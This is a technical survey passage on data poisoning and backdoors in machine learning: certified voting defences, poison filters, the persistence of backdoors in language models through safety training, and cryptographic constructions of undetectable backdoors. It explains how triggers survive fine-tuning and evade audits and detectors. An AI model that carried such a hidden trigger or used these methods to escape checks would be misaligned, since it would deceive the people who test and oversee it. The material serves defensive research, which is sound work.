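Partition aggregation assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a model's vote. For attackers who only change labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels each model can withstand, and then the fewest flips that would overturn the overall vote. The calculation is possible because the models are very wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler method.

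On CIFAR-10, ten such models gave a median certificate of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST, 12 models gave 356 flips and 1,200 gave 82. A single network trained on all the CIFAR-10 data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training set. The calculation is exact only in the limit of infinite network width. Levine and Feizi had reached a higher median for label flips on CIFAR-10 in 2020, 392, by splitting the training data into 1,000 parts and using a different base model. The advance by Mohgaonkar and colleagues is using far fewer models, which weakens the case for splitting the data so finely.

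Predictions can also be certified when a model learns from only a handful of labelled examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports 96% certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, an image benchmark for this kind of learning, when the attacker poisons three examples.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) argues that stability can be too strict a requirement for language models, because an answer may change its wording without becoming harmful. The paper therefore also certifies validity, meaning that an attacker within the budget cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word, with 60 votes for A, 30 for B and 10 for a harmful word C. An attacker can change the answer by moving 16 votes from A to B, but must move at least 26 votes from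 A to C to make C win.

Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a language model with about one billion parameters on each part. The median certificate against a switch to a different tool call was 249 examples, close to the maximum for 500 votes. The vote gave the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

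Free text is harder to certify because each token depends on the tokens before it. In a second experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided data about human preferences into 20 parts. Against one poisoned example, the best voting method guaranteed that, on average, about the first eight tokens of an answer would stay the same. Against nine poisoned examples, it guaranteed about one token on average.

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model. If that model contained a backdoor, the trigger could cause them all to give the same wrong answer, which would then receive a nearly perfect certificate. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open.

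Some researchers try to certify ordinary training, without voting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how much poison can affect training by gradient descent, and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims for exact answers for unmodified training. Scale is the main obstacle. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier gradient-based method gave useless bounds after a few training steps, and that an earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples.

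### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate shows that poison within the budget did not cause the answer. Protection against a backdoor also requires clean models to classify the triggered input correctly, as it did for voting over blocks in the previous section. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this condition explicitly. If all 250 clean spam filters let marked spam through, the vote would be unanimous and the wrong answer would get the largest possible certificate.

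One remedy is to certify against changes to the test input as well. Weber and colleagues' general theorem covers an attacker who changes the training set, the test input or both, provided the changes are small enough. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to derive guarantees against backdoors. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the outcome of training.

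Most certificates also allow the attacker to choose different poison for each test input, but a backdoor attacker has to make one poisoned training set work for many messages. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many predictions a single poisoned set could change. The attacker gains most by corrupting models that had been voting with the majority, and those models differ from one message to the next, which limits how many predictions one set can change. These differences may limit a backdoor attacker less, since a trigger makes many messages look alike to a corrupted model.

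Every certificate also depends on whoever ran the training. The guarantee fails if the trainer ignored the hash, let one poisoned example into every part or simply supplied 250 backdoored models, and the votes alone would not reveal this. (A later section covers dishonest trainers.)

### Certified budgets and real attacks

Partition aggregation needs about 2r parts to certify an answer against r inserted examples, even if every model agrees. The table applies this rule to attacks from earlier sections.

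| Attack | Poisoned examples | Parts needed | Training data in each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one face under another name | 5 | 10 | About 47 pictures per person |
| Sunglasses as a trigger | 57 | 114 | About 4 pictures per person |
| Spam filter with 1% poison | 460 | 920 | 50 emails |
| Gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model | 250 | 500 | 520 million tokens |

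Only the first row looks practical. Four pictures per person are very few for telling 1,283 people apart. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, 520 million tokens are enough for a language model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the one the company wanted. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant. This helps the defender in one way, because a fixed number of parts would be enough for any amount of text. With a large enough training set, each part could support a useful model, but the owner would have to pretrain and run 500 of them.

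Fine-tuning is more promising. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the median certificate of 249 for tool use is well above that. But the tasks differ, and Ghitu and Wicker calculated their certificates on ordinary prompts. A trigger could split the models' vote and make the certificate much smaller, even if none of the models had been trained on poisoned data.

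Voting may work better in practice than the certificates suggest. Ghitu and Wicker also poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote of 20 models could be certified against. In the worst case for a single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, and voting reduced this to 5.7%. However, the attack was not designed to defeat a vote. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), an attack designed for a single network that classifies the nodes of a graph likewise had little effect on a vote of 800 networks. The paper lists attacks tailored to such votes as an open problem.

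## Can the poison be filtered out, or the backdoor trained away?

A learner that knows which triggers an attacker might use can either train a model that resists them or detect that someone has tampered with the data. Without that knowledge, no method can always tell poison from genuine data. Further training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others.

### When the learner knows the possible triggers

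ERM accepts a backdoored filter because it checks each training example only as it stands. Manoj and Blum also study robust ERM, which here checks each example under every patch function the attacker may use. It minimises the robust loss, the share of training examples (x, y) with

h(patch(x)) ≠ y for at least one permitted patch.

The permitted patches include leaving the input unchanged. Because the patches preserve true labels, the true concept has zero robust loss on clean data.

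The learner keeps the hypothesis with the lowest robust loss if that loss is at most 2ε, and otherwise rejects the training set. A rejection proves tampering, since the true concept would have no robust loss on clean data. A hypothesis the learner keeps has robust loss of at most 2ε/(1−η) on the clean examples alone. Given on the order of (d′ + log(1/δ))/ε² clean examples, where d′ is the VC dimension of the robust loss, that hypothesis does nearly as well on new inputs, with or without a trigger. For linear classifiers in n dimensions and shifts up to a fixed length, d′ is at most n + 1, but for some classes it is infinite.

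Suppose the company in the two-dimensional spam example knows that the mark would be (0, 1). Of its 46,000 training emails, 460 are marked spam labelled "not spam". The backdoored filter sign(x₁ + 2x₂) fits every email as it stands, but it would pass the marked version of every genuine spam message, so its robust loss is about 50%. The true concept errs only on the poisoned emails, so its robust loss is 1%. The learner therefore returns the true concept, or rejects the data if 2ε is below 1%.

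Manoj and Blum tried this on the MNIST digits. The trigger was an X in the top left corner, the target label was 0, and no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. No efficient method is known for minimising a neural network's robust loss exactly, so they used adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered to mislead it. The robust losses in the table come from this training.

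| Poisoned fraction | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Robust loss, training data | Robust loss, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 13% | 9% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 24% | 11% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 27% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 41% | 19% |

The robust loss on the training data rises by roughly the poisoned fraction, as expected if the network does not learn the poisoned labels. This rise can warn of poisoning only if the defender knows that clean digits give a robust loss of about 9%. Error on ordinary test digits was 2% to 3% when up to 20% of the training data was poisoned and 6% when 30% was, compared with 1% to 2% for ordinary training. The defence also covers only triggers within the limit of 0.3, and the single bright pixel that Gu and colleagues used is well outside that limit.

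### Why robust learning and filtering are nearly equivalent

Most defences try to delete the poisoned examples and then retrain. Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, being able to filter out these examples is equivalent to being able to learn robustly, so a robust learner cannot really avoid the filtering problem.

For the first direction, the attacker may control up to 1/3 of the training set. Suppose a filter deletes at most a fraction ε of the clean examples, with ε no more than 1/10, and leaves a set on which some hypothesis has a robust loss of order ε. Minimising the robust loss on that set then gives a robust loss of order ε on new data. This holds even if some poison remains, because a hypothesis with low loss on the whole set must also have low loss on its clean part, and deleting a fraction ε of the clean examples changes the loss on them by at most ε.

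The second direction allows the attacker to poison up to 1/6 of the training set, and it needs a robust learner that can tolerate twice the actual poisoned fraction. The filter works as follows.

1. Minimise the robust loss on the whole training set, and stop if it is already of order ε.
2. Split the data at random into two halves and train the robust learner on each.
3. Let each hypothesis classify the other half, and delete every example whose label differs from the prediction.

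A robust hypothesis gives marked spam its true label, so it disagrees with nearly all the poisoned labels and few of the clean ones. Suppose 10% of 46,000 emails are poisoned, half of the real mail is spam, and the robust loss is 1%. Even if all the errors fell on spam, the filter would miss about 92 of the 4,600 poisoned emails on average and delete at most about 414 clean ones. The extra tolerance is needed because one half may by chance get more than its share of the poison. Manoj and Blum regard the factor of two as a limitation of their analysis.

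The result also applies to learners that are not designed to detect poison. If a vote over blocks of training data classifies marked spam correctly, most of the poisoned emails can be found by checking where the vote disagrees with the training labels. But the equivalence concerns the amount of data needed. It extends to computing time only where the robust loss can be minimised quickly, as it can for linear classifiers with suitable sets of shifts. Manoj and Blum left open which other problems allow both fast filtering and fast robust training.

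### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed a filter that does not need a list of possible triggers, which defenders rarely have. It assumes that poisoned examples produce unusual activations inside the trained network.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, they collect a late layer's activations on all examples with that label, find the direction in which the activations vary most, and score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They then delete the highest-scoring examples, removing 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain from scratch.

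To see why this can work, let η be the poisoned share of the examples with the target label. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the covariances of the two groups. The covariance of the mixture is

(1−η)Σ₁ + ηΣ₂ + η(1−η)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term adds a variance of η(1−η)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two averages. If that is large compared with σ², an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, the direction of greatest variance must lie close to Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are then separable if

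‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/η.

Under this condition, some threshold has less than a fraction η of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction η of the poisoned examples below it. The two groups' averages must be at least 7.7σ apart with 10% poison and 24.5σ apart with 1%. An attacker who needs less poison is therefore harder to catch.

The method doesn't work on raw pixels because images vary too much. Training helps the defender because the network amplifies the trigger, which alone predicts the label. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 marked images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main comparison, the filter deleted every poisoned image. In the worst run, in which marked airplanes were labeled "bird", 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. A filter can therefore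 miss some poisoned images and still stop the attack, as long as it leaves fewer than the attack needs.

An attacker can defeat the filter by keeping Δ small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that the network represents much like genuine images of the target class. When 100 of 800 images were poisoned this way, the filter flagged 135 images, but it caught none of the poisoned ones in most tests and about half of them in one, even though the experimenters had specified which class to check. Researchers were still adapting the filter in 2025, when *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applied it to models of program code.

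### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every filter needs an assumption of this kind. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained network more likely to answer "cat".

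Every photograph in that dataset is labelled correctly. An unpoisoned dataset could look the same if cats happened to wear hats more often than other animals. A filter that uses only the data has to treat the two datasets alike, so it will either delete genuine photographs from the unpoisoned one or keep the poison in the other.

An attacker may not need to poison the training data. A tennis ball already works as a trigger on ImageNet models because of how the photographs in the "tennis ball" class look. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained only on clean data contain natural counterparts of most injected backdoors.

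This argument does not contradict Manoj and Blum, because their learner is given information from outside the dataset, namely that the permitted patches never change the correct label. For example, someone who knows that a hat doesn't turn a dog into a cat can train the model to give the same label with or without the hat. A person who finds spam labelled "not spam" also uses outside information, because they recognise the error from knowing what spam looks like.

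### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with the feature when its training set contains exactly k other images with it, where a higher output means more confidence in the image's given label. The strength of the feature is

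s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k).

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in the same number of images. An effective attack has to raise g from a low value without poison to a high value with it, so the trigger's strength must be large for some k. A stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

To measure the strength of features without a list of them, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the output based on which other images were in the training set. Poisoned images raise one another's outputs, so their algorithm searches for the group with the largest total effect on its own members, after subtracting each image's average effect on the whole dataset. If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the formulas are accurate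 enough, that group is exactly the poisoned set. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so the algorithm runs a greedy search from many random starting points, scores images by how often they appear in the results, and usually deletes the highest-scoring 10%.

The table shows the share of triggered test images that the retrained model labelled correctly, for four of the eight attacks tested. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defence, assumes that poisoned examples do not help a model classify clean ones.

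| Attack | Poisoned fraction | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Only the new method stayed above 83% against all eight attacks, though inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against six of them. The new method lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

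The assumption failed in one dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Half of the training set already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets solved the problem, but the researchers noticed the failure because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would have to choose the subset size without that knowledge. Training 100,000 large language models would also be infeasible.

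### Further training on clean data

A defender who finds only some of the poison may not be able to fix the model by retraining, because the poison still in the data would plant the backdoor again (Schoepf and Foster, *Potion*, 2024). Their method instead edits the trained model so that it unlearns the trigger, using only the poison already found. This lowers accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *MUBox* (2025) finds that even when all the poison has been identified, the success of such unlearning varies widely with the type of attack and the setting.

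Often the defender has no list and can only train the model further on clean data. For the backdoored filter sign(x₁ + a·x₂) with a = 2, this may leave the backdoor intact. Gradient descent changes a by an amount proportional to x₂, which is zero for every clean email, so a stays at 2. Adding a penalty on large weights would shrink a.

A neural network uses mostly the same weights to process clean and triggered inputs, so training on clean data can damage a backdoor by accident. But the network does not have to lose the backdoor to reach low loss on clean inputs.

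*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of whether backdoors deliberately planted in language models survive standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) adds that backdoors for writing vulnerable code stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

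Adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place because a model can avoid penalties on the inputs that testers try by responding only to the exact trigger. If the testers never find that trigger, the training loss does not distinguish this model from a safe one.

Some backdoors are easier to remove. A simple imitation of assistant training almost erased the German backdoor of Souly and colleagues, as an earlier section described. Trigger length can also matter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of renewed safety training, while those with long triggers kept a high success rate after several rounds. With a short trigger, the activations in the middle layers still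 mostly reflected the harmful request, so training the model to refuse such requests also overwrote the backdoor.

Attackers can also design backdoors to persist through later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes P-Trojan, a 2026 attack that chooses trigger words for which the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task point in similar directions. Later training on the clean task should then weaken the backdoor less.

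### Unlearning one backdoor to remove another

Some recent work removes a known backdoor in the hope of also removing unknown ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six language models with up to eight backdoors each. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the passages contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing the backdoors that changed capitalization suppressed the French one too. Two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence survived nearly every removal aimed at the others.

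As a control, Bouger and colleagues trained the same model for the same 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, on text without triggers. All eight backdoors still worked. Removal spread from one backdoor to another when the two removals changed the model's internal activations in similar ways. But all the main triggers consisted of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on a backdoor whose trigger the researchers had replaced with a row of ten owl emojis.

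These results suggest that a defender could plant a second backdoor and then remove it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on Qwen3-8B, a language model they trained to use software tools. The attacker's triggers included a user location such as Reykjavik, and the malicious actions included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the others, the attacker's backdoor survived in whole or in part, or its trigger now set off the defender's action. The attacker's backdoor never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations.

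Unlearning the planted backdoor removed most of what was left of the original, whose success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Models with two to four original backdoors were more resistant, and planting another erased only 36% of the originals. But when the defender knew and unlearned one of the original triggers, the success rate of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. A cleaned model that behaved normally still had signs of the original trigger in its middle layers. None of these backdoors was designed to resist removal, and all the tests used one model.

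*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports the opposite result for a retriever, the component that finds documents for an AI search agent. After training on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes, with or without first deleting the smallest 30% of the weights, the trigger still lowered the agent's answer score by 23 to 30 points. Planting and unlearning a second backdoor did not remove the first either, even though the second's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can measure only the second backdoor, and so could not have distinguished this failure from the successes of Huang and colleagues.

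## Can a backdoor be planted so that no one can detect it?

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most cryptographers believe. For one family of networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. In all these results the attacker trains the model, or at least controls the random numbers used in training. (The next section takes up whether poisoned data alone can achieve the same.)

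*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a supplier to train a classifier for loan applications. The supplier delivers an accurate model but keeps a backdoor key, which shows how to alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The supplier could sell this service to applicants, telling each which final digits of the requested amount to change. The bank has the finished model and can test it as much as it likes.

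### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest training algorithm produces h, while the attacker's algorithm produces h̃ together with a key. A tester receives one of the two models and has to say which it is. The tester's advantage is

|Pr[tester says "backdoored", given h̃] − Pr[tester says "backdoored", given h]|.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. An efficient tester's running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter, such as the length of the key. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that parameter. The definition covers every efficient test, including those not yet invented, whereas experiments can show only that a backdoor escapes the detectors tried.

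A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. A white-box tester also gets the complete description of the model, including all its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who lacks the key but has seen many altered inputs is no better at making new ones than someone who has only the model. The definition makes this comparison because ordinary models also have adversarial examples, which anyone may be able to find.

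### A backdoor behind a signature

The simplest way to hide a backdoor from a black-box tester is to use a password. The model answers normally unless the least important bits of the input contain a secret string. If the string is random and 128 bits long, the chance that a billion test inputs include it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. But anyone who reads the model's code or sees one altered input can copy the password.

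A digital signature prevents this copying. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key, even after seeing signatures on many other messages. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker encoded in the message. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model h.

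The two models therefore differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. To tell them apart by queries, a tester must submit such an input, which requires producing a valid signature without the secret key. This is forgery, so the backdoor can't feasibly be detected by queries if forging signatures is infeasible.

Non-replicability follows similarly, because a new input that activates the backdoor would also contain a forged signature. The attacker's altered inputs might conceivably help someone find adversarial examples of another kind, but that person could get the same help without them. They could generate a pair of keys, replace the attacker's public key in the model with their own, and make as many altered inputs as they wanted to study.

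This construction works for any model and any training algorithm. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption. The main limitation is that the proof of undetectability covers only black-box testers. Someone who inspects the weights may notice that part of the network checks signatures, but still could not find an input that activates the backdoor.

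### A backdoor in the random numbers

The other main construction hides the backdoor from white-box testers, but only for a particular kind of model. Random Fourier features, a method from 2007, give a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

The trainer draws each vector gᵢ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps them fixed while learning the weights wᵢ from data.

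A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which gᵢ·s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the label flips, whatever weights the training produced. (The proof assumes that inputs are not extremely close to the decision boundary.)

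Anyone who knows s can see that the vectors lie in thin parallel layers along that direction, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". To anyone who doesn't know s, they look like ordinary Gaussian vectors. Methods such as spectral signatures, which look for a direction of unusual variance, don't detect the layers.

The proof shows that detecting the backdoor would solve a hard problem. If an efficient tester could tell backdoored models from clean ones, one could find out whether a set of vectors lies in layers by training a model on top of them and running the tester on it. Recognising the layers is at least as hard as two standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector, and the other is to find a full set of short independent vectors. Goldwasser and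 colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Under that assumption, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

The trigger can be small. For inputs with d coordinates, s needs to change only d^(1/c) of them, for any fixed whole number c. With d = 10,000 and c = 2, that is 100 coordinates. However, the lattice problem that protects the backdoor then has about 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, so a smaller trigger has weaker protection.

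This backdoor is replicable. The trainer adds the same s to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find s and use the backdoor themselves.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report an observation by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in this construction than the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but the key may give the trainer no power that others lack.

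The observation also implies that networks of this kind are easy to attack even when the trainer is honest. An outsider can easily check whether an adversarial example works, so any efficient method for finding them can also be used to test for a backdoor. The method must succeed about as often on honestly trained networks as on backdoored ones, because otherwise it would detect the backdoor.

### Which checks fail

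An undetectable backdoor must leave a model's accuracy on held-out data almost unchanged. Measuring that accuracy is an efficient black-box test, so it would expose a backdoored model that was noticeably less accurate than an honest one. Choosing test inputs cleverly or adapting them to earlier answers would not help the bank detect this kind of backdoor either.

Audits of outsourced training can also miss a backdoor. Suppose the bank specifies the algorithm and the data, and demands a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran exactly that computation. This would rule out the signature construction, because the agreed algorithm doesn't add a signature checker. But the supplier can plant the random-features backdoor while running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so the proof would still be valid. If the bank repeated the training with the random numbers that the supplier disclosed,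 it would get exactly the same model.

The bank can remedy this by supplying the random numbers itself, or by having several parties generate them jointly, provided at least one of them is honest. Either remedy works when the supplier contributes only computing power. If the bank also relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training, there may be no agreed procedure to check. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. Cryptographers faced a similar problem with Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that turned out to have a backdoor.

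Undetectable backdoors would also prevent any efficient certifier from reliably telling robust models from fragile ones. Suppose a training algorithm produces models with no adversarial examples, and someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. The backdoored models have an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test can tell them from the honest ones. If an efficient certifier approves the honest models 99% of the time, it must wrongly approve the backdoored ones almost as often, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor. For the same reason, an efficient certifier that almost never approves fragile models must reject nearly all the robust ones.

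The scope of this argument depends on what the certifier can see. If the certifier can only query the model, the signature construction makes the argument hold for every training algorithm. If it can also read the weights, the argument holds only for algorithms that have a white-box undetectable backdoor. Random Fourier features are not a convincing example of such an algorithm, because outsiders can easily attack the honestly trained models too.

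The argument also applies only to certificates for a model that someone else supplies. Someone who trains a model honestly can still use how they trained it to prove properties of the model, as in the voting certificates in an earlier section. The argument doesn't rule out methods that change how the model makes predictions either. For example, averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input may remove a backdoor without finding it.

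### When unlimited computing power does not help

With unlimited time, a tester could find the backdoors above by trying every possible key. Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that even an exhaustive search can't detect. They call it statistically undetectable because the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small. This distance is the largest advantage any tester can have in telling them apart, however long the test takes.

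The networks take n whole numbers as input. The first layer multiplies them by an m × n matrix A and passes on m values. The theorem is useful when m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer draws the entries of A from a standard Gaussian distribution and never changes them. Random matrices of this kind are often used to compress data because they roughly preserve the distances between inputs. Later layers can learn freely as long as they do not stretch or shrink distances too much.

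The backdoor is a vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, and so does the whole network, even though the two inputs are √n apart. In the more familiar kind of adversarial example, a small change to the input causes a large change in the output.

The case m = 1 shows why this is so hard to detect. The matrix is then a single list of n random numbers, and z puts a plus or minus sign in front of each so that they add up to nearly zero. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs, so a long list almost certainly has an extremely good choice, but finding it is hard. The dishonest trainer chooses the signs first and then draws numbers to suit them. The resulting list looks like any other because honest lists also have good choices of signs, but this trainer already knows one.

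Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. They also give a lower bound on the backdoor's strength, which is how many times closer the trainer's colliding outputs are than the closest pair an efficient outsider can find. This bound is of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

again up to logarithmic factors, where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

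If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about 10% and the strength about 10²⁷/β, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a network with ten layers of leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01, each layer contributes a factor of 100 to β in the worst case. This reduces the guaranteed strength to about ten million, and with 14 such layers the bound would guarantee nothing.

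An advantage of order √(m/n) is small when n is large, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A tester can achieve it, up to a constant factor, by adding up the squares of all the entries of A. Each row of a backdoored matrix has almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the expected sum by about m. In the example, the expected sum is about 999,900 instead of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so a tester who guessed on this basis would be right about 51.4% of the time. The random-features construction has a stronger guarantee against efficient testers, who have only a negligible advantage, but the guarantee does not cover testers with unlimited time.

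The guarantee is much weaker for small networks. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256, the same test could be correct up to about 58% of the time, and the bound on the strength is too low to guarantee anything.

In other experiments, with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, Bogdanov and colleagues planted much stronger backdoors. The planted vector brought the first layer's output 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best result of three search methods. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong. Matrices of that size without a planted backdoor almost never have a vector with a comparable effect, so an exhaustive search would reveal that the trainer had planted one. The researchers think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it.

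The harm from such a collision would depend on the task. The network's unchanged answer is correct if adding z leaves the true label alone, but if z changes the label, the answer is an error under error-region risk, though not under corrupted-input risk. Changing each pixel of a photograph by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 is practically invisible, so the researchers used a larger multiple of z in their demonstration to make the difference visible. They suggest that attackers could use collisions to cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. They also describe a benign use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who made the model.

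The construction also has different implications for robustness certificates. Honest networks must nearly always contain such collisions too, since otherwise an exhaustive search could distinguish them from backdoored ones. The trainer knows about a weakness that, under the lattice assumptions, nobody else can find efficiently, but hasn't made a robust model fragile.

### What the constructions assume

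Two other papers obtain white-box undetectability for a wider range of models by assuming more. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. They also assume that honest suppliers scramble their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets. A malicious supplier can then use any training method and still plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use.

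In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) study pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. They assume that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell whether random data vary slightly more in some hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. They also assume that the classifier's answers have enough margin that a little random noise in its weights won't change them. Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the clean classifier, whereas the 2022 definition compares it with an honestly trained model. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a test that detects the noise. They argue that a sound detector should not reject harmless models just because they are noisy. But a buyer who knows that honest suppliers don't add noise could reasonably be suspicious of it.

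| Construction | What the tester may see | Models covered | What keeps the backdoor hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Answers only | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Random features | Everything except the key | One hidden layer of random features | Lattice problems are hard |
| Obfuscation | The whole released model | Models that honest suppliers also obfuscate | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
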